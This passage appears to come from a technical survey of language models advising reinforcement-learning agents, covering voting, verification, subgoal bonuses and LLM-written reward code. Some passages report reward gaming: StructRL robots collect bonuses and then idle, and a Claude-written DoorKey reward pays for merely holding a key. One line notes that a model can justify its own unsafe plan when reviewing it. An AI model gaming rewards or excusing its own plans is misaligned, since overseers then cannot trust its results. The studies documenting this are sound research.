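Votes help much less when the answers go wrong together. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents this with a shared failure, a condition that strikes some cases and raises every voter's error rate at once. Suppose the room description misleads the model in one case out of five, so that every answer is wrong, and each answer is right 87.5% of the time in the other cases. A single answer is still right 70% of the time, but voting adds little:

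| Number of answers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one case in five misleads every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 80% |

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that a method that picks one of several answers can't be right more often than at least one of those answers is right. Voting is least likely to fix systematic plan errors, like those that left Llama without a single perfect plan in 1,000 levels of one maze.

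A model that answers the same question repeatedly often repeats the same mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, collecting 50 answers to each question per run. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly. Asking the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for a chain of thought made its individual answers about seven percentage points more accurate, but made agreement only marginally better at predicting correctness. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller, exploratory check on three newer Claude models also found overconfidence.

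Different models also share mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

N voters with an average pairwise correlation of ρ are worth about N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 among trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, so their three votes were worth 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if the votes had been independent.

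Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a checker from another company helps so little. They define *false agreement* as two models accepting the same false claim. Its rate depends on the models' error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models with independent errors and error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to about 2.5%. Gorbett and colleagues read the judgements of 15 open models from their internal activations and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. False agreement barely changed, going from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activations and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. It is usually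 better to choose a more accurate checker than one that is merely different.

They also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. An adviser could judge "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked" in separate prompts. If it accepts both, it must be wrong about one. The check misses cases where the model consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, and such errors are common. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers.

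A second model may also offer a rival explanation that sounds just as good. In *MIRA*'s Distracted DoorKey, GPT-o4-mini and Gemini gave conflicting advice. Both arguments sounded plausible, but only GPT-o4-mini's, that the learner must already have the key, fitted the situation. Comparing the two answers would have revealed the disagreement but not which model was right, and asking Gemini three times might have produced the same mistake each time. Telling the models what the learner was carrying would have resolved the disagreement.

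The researchers switched off the screening unit and replaced GPT-o4-mini with Gemini in the same phase. Learning slowed and the final reward fell slightly, but either change could be responsible, so the case does not test the screening unit on its own.

### Judging the advised action separately

An agent can also evaluate advice for itself before acting on it. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six frontier models advice from another model while they navigated websites, chose among online listings or selected a code fix. Deliberately bad advice cut their success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and good advice raised it by 19.9. Yet when asked, the models could tell good advice from bad, valuing the badly advised actions at −0.47 on average and the well-advised ones at 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1.

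Robinson and colleagues therefore built a filter from three separate queries. The first extracts the recommended action, the second rates that action without access to the adviser's argument, and the third chooses an action without any advice. The ratings update a trust score, which starts at 0.5. The agent follows the advice only if this score exceeds an estimate of how well the agent performs alone.

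The filter recovered 36.4 points of the loss from bad advice but gave up 17.2 points of performance under good advice. Robinson and colleagues say it largely retains the benefit of good advice, but their averages suggest it mostly makes the agent ignore advice of either kind. The reason is the formula, which gives a trust score of 0.5 + v²/4 after one positive rating v. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time alone would need a rating of about 0.9 before it followed the advice, and two of the three tasks involve only one decision. This kind of filter is better suited to an adviser that may be hostile than to one that is usually right.

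### Giving uncertain advice less weight

A filter can reduce the influence of advice as the adviser becomes less certain, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024) did this in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*. Their adviser was BERT, a small, older language model that gives an action without written reasoning. They trained it on 21,500 MiniGrid states labelled with the best action, and it reached 90% accuracy. It guided a learner that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt stated whether the learner was carrying the key, information that was missing in Distracted DoorKey.

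The method runs the same prompt through BERT several times, randomly switching off a tenth of its internal units each time, and averages the resulting action probabilities. The *entropy* H of the average measures how spread out it is, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even spread. The learner then draws its action from a mixture:

P(a) = (1 − H) × P_adviser(a) + H × P_learner(a)

In one example, the adviser wrongly recommended turning right, with a probability of about 62% and an entropy of 0.67, so its advice received a weight of only 0.33. If the learner's own policy gave that turn a 20% chance, the mixture would give it about 34%. In another example, BERT without the repeated runs recommended walking into a wall with an entropy of only 0.23, which would give the mistake a weight of 0.77.

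Shoaeinaeini and Harrison report the area under the reward curve over 3,040 training episodes, where higher is better:

| Method | Area under the reward curve |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 938 |
| Advice whose weight falls steadily to zero | 2,978 |
| Advice from a single run | 4,240 |
| Advice averaged over several runs | 4,319 |

Averaging over several runs added less than 2% to the result from a single run, which could easily be chance because every experiment used the same random seed. The large improvement came from the advice itself. Part of the final score reflects BERT's skill, since BERT keeps steering the learner whenever it is confident, whereas the steadily fading method leaves the learner on its own by the end.

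*Calibration* means that stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so advice given with 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. Averaging reduced the standard measure of calibration error only from 0.16 to 0.15. With averaging, the entropy exceeded 0.5 in 80% of cases where the advice was wrong, compared with 76% for a single run. One in five wrong recommendations therefore still received more weight than the learner's own policy.

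### Asking for help with a statistical guarantee

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a guarantee. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robot planning in a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. KnowNo keeps every option above a threshold, acts if only one remains, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

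KnowNo sets the threshold using a calibration set of situations for which people have marked the correct option. For each situation, the system records 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option. With 400 situations and a target success rate of 85%, it takes the 341st lowest score, since 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. If that score were 0.72, KnowNo would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.28. In DoorKey, probabilities of 0.55 for fetching the key, 0.30 for opening the door and 0.10 for going to the goal would leave two options, so the robot would ask for help.

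This procedure guarantees that the kept options include the correct one at least 85% of the time, however poor the model's probabilities are. A worse model keeps more options and needs help more often. With a target of 85%, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2L both reached 87% success in planning, but GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of trials and PaLM-2L in 67%.

The 85% is an average over new situations and possible calibration sets, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular room. Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold slightly so that, with 99% probability, the calibration set they collected achieves the target rate. For plans with several steps, they score each calibration sequence by its least confident correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

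The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The calibration situations and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The text given to the model describes the objects correctly.
- The person gives the right answer when asked.
- The robot can carry out the chosen step.

In a test with a target of 75%, a robot arm sorting food items completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it asked for help in 92% of trials. A person cannot help that often when a learner needs a million episodes. The learner could ignore the advice whenever several options remain, but the guarantee would not cover the choices it then made alone. Reinforcement learning also makes the first assumption harder to meet, because the learner reaches different situations as its policy changes. A calibration set from the start of training may not represent the rooms and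 positions in which the learner needs help later.

### Testing a plan against written rules

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed having a language model guess plans and an outside program check them. If a plan fails, the program reports the errors and the model tries again. With a standard plan validator as the checker, this method solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in a delivery task. GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of similar Blocksworld problems. The method solved only about 10% of problems in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, because the checker can only choose among the plans the model produces.

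A plan that passes the check follows the checker's rules, but those rules may be wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model can help draft the rules, with a person correcting the draft. In DoorKey, if the draft omitted the rule that a key opens only doors of its own colour, the checker would accept plans that use the wrong key.

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had the language model do the whole translation. It turned each plan into a set of states and permitted transitions, and the goal into *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. A program called a *model checker* then determined whether the plan satisfied the goal. In DoorKey, picking up the key would make "has key" true, opening the door would require "has key", and the goal would be "eventually, the learner is at the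 goal". A plan with only the step "go to the goal" would fail, because the door would never open.

| Model and method | Plans left undecided | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation and model checker | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5, translation and model checker | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% |

The formal check made both models less accurate. If undecided plans count as failures, GPT-5's translations led to the right verdict on about 89% of all plans. The model checker evaluates its input correctly, but some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully capturing the original plan. The method was a cautious filter, since only about 0.6% of the plans it approved were invalid, while it rejected about 7% of the valid plans on which it reached a verdict.

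These results also contradict part of the 2024 argument. Kambhampati and colleagues held that language models could not check plans, and found that GPT-4 did worse at a map-colouring puzzle when it criticised its own solutions, because it rejected correct ones. GPT-5's direct judgements were almost perfect, though on short textbook problems with clearly stated rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which a model acting as critic reaches up to 90% recall with 100% precision. It also warns that a model can justify its own unsafe plan when reviewing it. Model checking gets harder as plans get longer, because the number of states to examine grows quickly. None of the studies in the survey applied it to realistic tasks, which may take hundreds of actions.

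### Replanning after a failure

If no one can write the rules for checking a plan, the agent can test it in the environment. Inner Monologue, a robot system from 2022, adds reports of success or failure and descriptions of the scene to the language model's prompt as the robot works. DEPS, a planner for the game Minecraft, asks the model to explain why a step failed before it writes a new plan. This approach can catch unsupported plans that a confidence test would pass. For example, if the model is confident that there is a door at (2, 2), the feedback will show the mistake when the learner tries to open it and finds a wall.

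Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a simulator checks the plans in many such systems, so their success is not evidence that the model can verify plans alone. The feedback also has to identify what went wrong. If an agent receives no reward for 250 steps, that shows it failed, but not whether it chose the wrong door or never reached the right one.

A plan that passes every check may still not be the best guide. *MIRA* compares its method with one that uses a verifier to correct the language model's plans before turning them into extra rewards. In Distracted DoorKey, the method with the verifier learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower reward. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the verifier may not be the cause.

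Relying on replanning does little harm in DoorKey, where a learner that walks to the wrong place can turn round, but it does much more where mistakes are permanent. In RedBlueDoor, another of *MIRA*'s test environments, the learner must open a red door before a blue one, and opening the blue door first ends the episode. Only checking the plan beforehand can prevent that failure, though a report of it can improve the next attempt.

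## Subgoals as targets, bonuses and choices of skill

The training program can use a plan to show the learner its current subgoal, give it a bonus for reaching that subgoal, or choose among skills the learner already has. A *skill* is a learned behaviour, such as "go to the door", that lasts many actions and that the agent can call as one unit.

### Targets and bonuses

An ordinary policy, π(a | o), chooses an action from the observation alone. A *subgoal-conditioned* policy, π(a | o, g), also receives the current subgoal. A DoorKey learner on the same square can therefore head for the key under one subgoal and for the door under another. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues fix the list of subgoals at the start of an episode and give the learner one subgoal at a time, moving to the next when the learner reaches the current one.

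They also add a bonus to the reward:

r = r_task + α(1 − t_g ÷ t_max)

Here r_task is the environment's own reward, t_g is the time the learner took to reach the subgoal, t_max is the step limit, and α sets the weight of the bonus. The learner earns the extra term only at the step where it reaches the current subgoal. With α = 0.2 and a limit of 250 steps, the twelve-action DoorKey solution would earn:

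| Event | Step | Task reward | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | 2 | 0 | 0.198 |
| Opens the door | 7 | 0 | 0.194 |
| Reaches the goal | 12 | 0.957 | 0.190 |

A learner that picks up the key and then wanders until time runs out now earns 0.198 instead of 0. PPO can therefore reinforce picking up the key long before the learner first reaches the goal.

The two versions of the work define t_g differently. In the 2024 version, Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues count the steps taken to achieve that subgoal, whereas the 2025 journal version uses the time step at which the learner achieves it. Suppose a learner needs 100 steps to find the key and ten more to open the door. Opening the door earns 0.192 under the 2024 definition and 0.112 under the 2025 one, because under the later definition the 100 steps spent finding the key reduce the reward for the door as well as the reward for the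 key.

The weight α matters because some of the suggested subgoals are wrong. With α = 0.2, the three DoorKey bonuses add up to at most 0.6, less than the reward for finishing quickly. With α = 1, they could add up to almost 3, and the agent would get far more reward from following the list than from completing the task. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 1. High weights were impractical in ObstructedMaze1Dlhb, where about half or more of the subgoals were wrong. In KeyCorridorS6R3, where most were right, learning was about 40% less efficient at 0.2 than at higher weights. They chose 0.2 as a compromise.

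A wrong subgoal can also keep the learner from earning bonuses for later subgoals. If the adviser gives the key's position as a spot inside a wall, the learner can never reach that spot, so it earns no bonus for the door either.

### Goals for exploration: ELLM

An earlier method, ELLM, used a language model to suggest things worth trying when the agent had no task. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) wanted to improve on exploration methods that reward an agent for anything new. An agent rewarded this way can endlessly find new but useless things to do, such as trying every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house.

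At each step, a program describes the agent's situation in words and asks the language model for goals. A second program describes what the agent has just done, such as eating a plant. A small language model turns each suggested goal and the description of the action into lists of numbers, which are compared to find the goal most similar to the action. If that similarity exceeds a threshold, the agent earns a reward equal to it. The program removes goals that the agent has already achieved in the same episode, which proved essential.

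Du and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, using OpenAI's Codex model to suggest goals. They made the game slightly easier and gave the agent many pointless actions that common sense could rule out. Of the suggested goals, 64.9% were sensible and achievable, 16.4% made no sense, 13.6% did not fit the situation, and 5.0% were impossible in the game. Among the goals that earned a reward, a similar share (66.5%) were sensible and achievable, but 32.4% made no sense.

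Without any task reward, the agent learned to unlock about six of the game's achievements per episode. An agent with perfect suggestions unlocked about nine, and agents that sought only novelty unlocked fewer than three. Du and colleagues then had the trained agent choose half of a new agent's exploratory actions while the new agent learned seven specific tasks. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven, although results varied widely across tasks and runs.

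They also tested a simulated household robot that had to put five misplaced objects where they belonged. The language model answered a yes-or-no question about every pairing of an object with a place. It rejected wrong places at least 87% of the time, but its accuracy on right places ranged from 50% to 87.5% across four rooms. The robot did much better in the two rooms where the model recognised the right places more often.

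Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe in Crafter, so the agent had no reward to draw it towards that skill. Omissions like this did lasting damage because a learner can discover that a bad suggestion doesn't help, but nothing shows it that a good one is missing.

### Several routes to the same goal: LgTS

In DoorKey, the subgoals must be completed in a particular order, which ELLM does not supply. In *LgTS*, Shukla, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked a language model for several complete sequences of subgoals and let the learner find out which one worked. Their version of DoorKey had two keys, either of which opened the door, and a patch of lava that ended the episode.

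The prompt listed the objects, the start, the goal and three kinds of fact (being at a place, holding an object, and a thing being unlocked), but no map. The researchers asked Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, for four different routes. Their published example contains these:

1. take key 1, unlock the door, reach the goal
2. take key 2, unlock the door, reach the goal
3. unlock the door, reach the goal
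4. take key 2, reach the goal

The last two routes cannot work because one leaves out the key and the other leaves out the door. A program merges the routes into a graph whose links are small tasks, such as getting from "holding key 2" to "door unlocked", and the learner trains a separate policy for each link.

Another program, the teacher, divides up the practice time. It usually picks the link with the highest score, gives the learner a short session on it, and updates the score to a weighted average of the old score and the latest result. Links on which the learner makes no progress therefore get little practice. When the learner has mastered one way of reaching a state, the teacher drops the remaining links that lead only there. To get to the starting point of the next link, the learner follows the policies it has already trained.

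Shukla and colleagues compared this with the same procedure run on a correct graph from an oracle:

| Test | Steps, language model's graph (millions) | Success | Steps, oracle's graph (millions) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey with two keys | 3.98 | 92% | 2.67 | 94% |
| With irrelevant objects added | 4.64 | 84% | 3.21 | 90% |
| With synonyms in the prompt | 4.87 | 81% | 2.67 | 94% |
| Search and rescue | 11.3 | 76% | 8.61 | 87% |

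With the language model's graph, the agent needed 31% to 82% more steps than with the correct one. The synonyms, such as "code" for "key", added the most steps, which fits Debnath and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar names make planning worse.

Four other methods succeeded at most 5% of the time on the basic task after 50 million steps. One of them, which never succeeded, used the language model's graph only to give bonuses to a single policy for getting closer to the goal. Shukla and colleagues explain that the agent greedily went for key 1 and could not learn to reach the door from there. Offering alternatives therefore helped only when the learner could practise each link separately and abandon the bad ones.

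In exchange for this flexibility, the learner ends up with a chain of policies rather than one, and the method needs a program that can check at every moment which facts are true. It also aims for a working route rather than the shortest one, because the teacher may drop a link that belonged to a better route.

### One list per episode

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues returned to a single ordered list and a single policy. They compared their learners with AMIGo and L-AMIGo, in which a second network learns from scratch to set goals for the learner, expressed in language in L-AMIGo's case. The 2024 version reports learning 30 to 200 times faster than these methods, and the journal version reports 90–99% fewer training steps, or 10 to 100 times faster.

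These ratios are rough because in several environments the rival methods had not learned the task after a billion steps. The comparison also favours the new method, whose simulated adviser starts from the oracle's correct list and adds errors, while the rivals' teachers had to learn which goals were useful. The experiment shows how fast a learner improves with mostly correct subgoals, but anyone who can write the oracle could use its list directly.

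There is nevertheless a reason to train with errors. The researchers trained some learners on perfect subgoals and others on simulated ones, then tested both with subgoals from the real language models. The table gives average success rates:

| Form of subgoal | Llama, after perfect subgoals | Llama, after simulated subgoals | DeepSeek, after perfect subgoals | DeepSeek, after simulated subgoals |
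|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 73% | 98% | 55% | >99% |
| Object | 63% | 90% | 74% | 92% |
| Sentence | 63% | 78% | 72% | 86% |

Learners trained only on perfect advice relied on it too much. DeepSeek's positions were wrong more than half the time in every environment, so a learner that succeeds almost every time with them has probably learned to give them little weight.

Learners generally trained faster with more accurate advisers. With position subgoals, learners guided by simulated Llama needed up to 45% fewer steps than those guided by simulated DeepSeek. The best form of subgoal depended on distance. Naming the object worked better in small rooms, where the learner could usually see it. In large environments, a description does not help a learner that cannot see the object, but a position at least gives a direction, though a wall may block the direct path.

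The two versions of the work differ on how much position subgoals help in KeyCorridorS6R3, the largest environment. In the 2024 version, the learner struggled with position subgoals even when they were perfect. In the journal version, it needed 7% fewer steps with position subgoals than with object subgoals, and 40% fewer than with sentences. The 2024 version used five training runs and the journal version three, too few to treat a 7% difference as settled.

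### Removing the bonus or the subgoal

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues then removed each half of the method in turn. When learners saw their subgoals but earned no bonus, they solved only two of the six environments, MultiRoomN2S4 and ObstructedMaze1Dlh, which have the shortest distances between rewards. When learners earned the bonus but could not see the subgoal, they learned about as well as with the full method, though also seeing the subgoal made learning about 15% faster in KeyCorridorS6R3 and 12.5–20% faster in ObstructedMaze1Dlh.

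The difference comes from how PPO learns. A subgoal shown to the learner is a few extra numbers in its input, and it learns to use them only when rewards depend on them. If every episode ends with a reward of 0, nothing teaches the learner to connect "key" in its input with walking to the key. A bonus works even if the input doesn't show what it was for, because PPO makes the actions that led to it more likely.

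Du and colleagues found the same pattern in Crafter, where showing the agent its suggested goals did not significantly help during free exploration. But in later tests, when they gave trained agents the right sequence of subgoals for a new task, agents that could read goals did better than those that could not. Seeing subgoals may matter more for directing a trained agent towards a new task than for learning the original one.

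The ablation also has a practical benefit, because a learner that never sees its subgoals does not need an adviser after training, and the mismatch between perfect and real advice disappears. But the learner also never sees the plan or the reasoning behind it, so the language model influences it only by deciding which events earn a bonus.

### When the least accurate adviser trains the best agent

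On KeyCorridorS6R3, DeepSeek was the worst of the three advisers and named the right object only about three times in four. Yet learners guided by its simulated version did best, with both object subgoals and sentences.

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues hypothesize that wrong subgoals can help the learner early on. The environment is large, so the first correct subgoal, the key, is often too far away to reach by luck, while a wrong subgoal is often closer. Reaching the wrong one earns the learner a bonus, which would teach it to follow subgoals. Since most subgoals are still correct, it would also learn the real task.

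They tested the idea by training a learner for a million steps on subgoals close to its starting position before switching to the usual ones. This first phase made later training more efficient. The result supports the claim that easy subgoals help at the beginning, but it does not show that nearby mistakes caused DeepSeek's advantage, because the easy subgoals came in a separate phase, while DeepSeek's mistakes continued throughout training. A more direct test would compare wrong subgoals near the learner with wrong ones far away, at the same error rate.

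The result is also weaker evidence about DeepSeek than it seems, because the learner never trained on the model's actual errors. The program instead simulated mistakes by substituting other objects in the level. Replacing about a quarter of the correct subgoals this way helped in one large environment, but that does not show that a weaker language model is a better teacher.

### Choosing among skills

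An agent that already has skills such as "pick up the yellow key" only needs to call them in the right order. This is a form of *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, in which a high-level policy chooses skills and each skill produces the individual movements.

SayCan, a robot system that Ahn and colleagues published in 2022, leaves the choice to two scores. A language model scores how relevant each skill is to the instruction, and a learned value function estimates the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplies the two and carries out the skill with the highest product. The following invented numbers show how this could work for a DoorKey learner that does not yet have the key:

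| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Open the door | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Go to the goal | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The language model ranks the door first, perhaps because the mission mentions opening it, but the estimate of success corrects the mistake. Once the learner holds the key, the chance of opening the door rises and the choice changes. The estimate corrects only for steps that are currently impossible. If the room contained two keys that were equally easy to pick up, their estimates would be equal and the choice would depend only on the language model's ranking, even if only one key fitted the door.

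Prakash, Oates and Mohsenin (2023), in *LLM Augmented Hierarchical Agents*, let the agent learn the order of skills from experience and used the language model only to nudge it. For each skill, they gave GPT-3.5 the goal and the last two skills used, and asked whether the agent should use this skill next. They counted a yes as 1 and a no as 0, converted the answers with a function called log-softmax, and added them to the chooser's own scores with a weight λ:

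P(skill) = softmax(chooser's scores + λ × log-softmax(answers))

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. With λ = 1, a yes therefore multiplies a skill's odds by *e*, about 2.7, relative to a skill that got a no.

An untrained chooser scores all three of DoorKey's skills at 0, so without advice it picks each one a third of the time. If the language model outputs yes only for fetching the key, the probability of that skill rises to 2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1 + 1), or 58%. If the advice is equally good at every stage, the chance of choosing correctly three times in a row rises from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 5.

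Experience can override bad advice. Suppose the chooser has learned to score the key 2 and the other skills 0, while the language model says yes only to the door. The chooser still picks the key 67% of the time. By the end of training, λ has fallen to 0, and the chooser picks the key 79% of the time with the same scores. The language model's influence also weakens as the number of skills grows. With twenty skills, a single yes raises a skill's probability only from 5% to about 13%.

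Prakash and colleagues tested this on three MiniGrid tasks with keys and locked doors. In one, some rooms had defective keys, and the instructions specified which rooms to avoid. The agent learned faster than both a hierarchical agent without advice and one with hand-written bonuses for each subtask. A version that only followed the language model's advice, with no estimate of success and no learning, performed comparably. This suggests that the model's yes-or-no answers were already good on these tasks, and that the main benefit of learning was that the agent no longer needed the language model.

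The comparison leaves out the training that the skills required. The researchers trained them beforehand with PPO and hand-written rewards, so the agent did not have to discover how to pick up a key or unlock a door.

### Using the order of subgoals in recorded data

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded attempts, for example because new ones would be dangerous. An adviser can change the rewards attached to these recordings, but it cannot influence what the agent tries.

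STO-RL does this with the stages described earlier, in which a language model assigns each position in a maze to a numbered stage. Gu and colleagues give every moment a score, called a *potential*, based on the time step t, the time limit T and the stage k:

Φ = −(t ÷ T) × (1 ÷ k)

They then add γΦ(next moment) − Φ(current moment) to the recorded reward. This form of shaping is meant to speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

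With a limit of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the values for the two simplest tasks, the potential at step 50 in stage 1 is −0.50. If the agent moves into stage 2, the new potential is −0.51 ÷ 2 = −0.255, and the added reward is 0.50 − 0.99 × 0.255, or about +0.25. If it stays in stage 1, the added reward is about −0.005, a small penalty that applies at each step of delay. The bonus for progress is much smaller at later stages, because 1 ÷ k changes less as k grows. Moving from stage 9 to stage 10 at the same time step would add only 0.005, so the method gives little encouragement near the end of a long plan.

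On two small grid worlds, STO-RL and its three rivals all found the shortest path every time, and STO-RL got there in fewer training rounds. Two mazes with continuous movement separated them more clearly. Gu and colleagues made 1,000 recordings for each maze and tested each trained agent 100 times:

| Method | Success in the U-shaped maze | Success in the medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| Offline learner, no subgoals | 24% | 17% |
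| Offline learner that finds its own subgoals | 47% | 38% |
| Imitation, with the language model's subgoals as input | 21% | 58% |
| STO-RL | 68% | 55% |

STO-RL uses the same algorithm as the learner without subgoals, so the gap between those two rows is the best measure of what the extra rewards added. The imitation method had the same subgoals as STO-RL but used them as targets rather than rewards. Its score differed from STO-RL's by three points in the medium maze, which could easily be chance over 100 tests, but it did far worse in the U-shaped maze. STO-RL's attempts in the medium maze were also about 26 steps shorter on average.

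### How finely to divide a task

*STRUCTRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewarding more subgoals helps more, using robots controlled by *vision-language-action models*, which take in images and text and output physical movements. Before training, Claude Opus 4.8 divided each kitchen task into subtasks and put them in order. To pack lunch, for example, the robot opens the box, adds the chicken and the apple in either order, and closes the box. A program then checked the simulator to see when the robot had completed each subtask.

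The robot earns a bonus for a subtask only if it has already completed everything that must come before it, so closing an empty lunch box earns nothing. The size of the bonus depends on speed:

bonus = 0.6 ÷ (1 + T ÷ T_d)

T is the time the robot took, and T_d is the average time in human demonstrations. The robot receives a reward of 0.3 if it matches the average demonstration time, 0.4 if it takes half as long, and 0.2 if it takes twice as long. It receives a further 2.0 for completing the whole task.

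On 16 long kitchen tasks, the robot model GR00T-N1.5 succeeded 38.6% of the time after learning from demonstrations. The best competing reinforcement-learning method raised that to 41.5%, and StructRL raised it to 49.1%. Most of the gain came from subtask rewards, which raised success from 41.3% to 47.4% in a separate comparison. Adjusting for speed added 0.5 points, and enforcing the subtask order added another 1.3. Success also depended on which model produced the subtasks, and was 45.7% with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

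Yin and colleagues then varied the number of rewarded subtasks and trained a separate robot policy at each level:

| Rewarded subtasks per task, on average | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1 | 45.9% |
| 2.4 | 49.1% |
| 5 | 50.4% |
| 10 | 46.6% |
| 14 | 44.1% |
| 29 | 43.6% |
| 52 | 37.6% |

One bonus per task brought more than half of the total improvement. Success peaked at about five bonuses per task, although the difference in success between 2.4 and 5 bonuses is close to the variation between repeated evaluations. With 52 subtasks, the robot did worse than with no subtask rewards.

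At 2.4, a robot putting leftovers away earns bonuses for getting the chicken into the bowl, the vegetable into the bowl and the bowl into the fridge. At 5, it also earns one for grasping each item. At 52, each of those six steps becomes ten or eleven checkpoints, such as moving the gripper slightly closer to the chicken. The robot can pass many of these without putting any food away.

Two controlled tests separated the causes of the decline. In one, the researchers kept the five-subtask division but gave most bonuses slightly earlier, for example partway through a grasp rather than at its completion. Success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%. In the other, they kept 14 subtasks but capped the total bonus, which raised success from 44.1% to 47.7%. The total matters because at the demonstrations' pace, five subtasks earn 1.5, less than the 2.0 for finishing, while 52 earn 15.6. Some robots collected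 their bonuses and then stood idle until time ran out. Giving larger bonuses for speed did not fully prevent this, because waiting does not reduce the bonuses a robot has already collected.

This decline does not contradict the KeyCorridorS6R3 result, where nearer subgoals appeared to help, because the simulated mistakes there replaced correct subgoals instead of adding to them. The learner still had three subgoals worth at most 0.2 each, so even the easiest ones could not make collecting bonuses more rewarding than finishing the task.

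## Reward functions written by a language model

In the subgoal methods, researchers wrote the bonus formula, and the language model only named the events that would earn the bonus. A language model can also write the formula. It receives a description of the task and a list of the variables that a program can read, and returns a short function that computes the learner's reward at every step. *Reward shaping* means adding intermediate rewards to the task's own reward. Having the model write these rewards as code requires little computation from the model, because the learner can then train for millions of steps without calling it again.

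Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, obtained a DoorKey function from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Its main lines amount to this:

```
first time the learner picks up the key:   reward + 0.20
first time the learner opens the door:     reward + 0.25
every step while holding the key:          reward + 0.01
```

The first two lines are a correct plan. The third gives the agent as much reward for holding the key for 25 steps as for opening the door, although it looks like harmless encouragement.

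### From a task description to working code

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. The prompt contained a one-sentence goal, a description of the robot and objects as Python classes with named attributes, and a list of useful mathematical functions. One variant also included an expert's reward function for a similar task.

One task was to push a chair to a marked spot. In its code comments, GPT-4 divided the task into three stages: approach the chair, push it towards the target, and keep it from falling over. It then wrote a reward term for each stage based on something measurable, such as the distance from gripper to chair, the chair's speed or its tilt, and added up the terms. The plan was sensible, but the code rewarded all the stages at once, so the learner did not master the task. When given an expert's reward function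 as an example, GPT-4 made some rewards conditional on the robot being close to the chair, and the learner succeeded.

The simplest test of reward code is to run it. If it crashes, the program sends the error message to the model, which tries again. This cut the share of faulty functions from about 10% to almost none. Xie and colleagues also read 200 functions that had not gone through this step. Most of the faults came from GPT-4 using an attribute that belonged to a different object or did not exist. A test run catches nonexistent attributes but can miss a real one that means something else.

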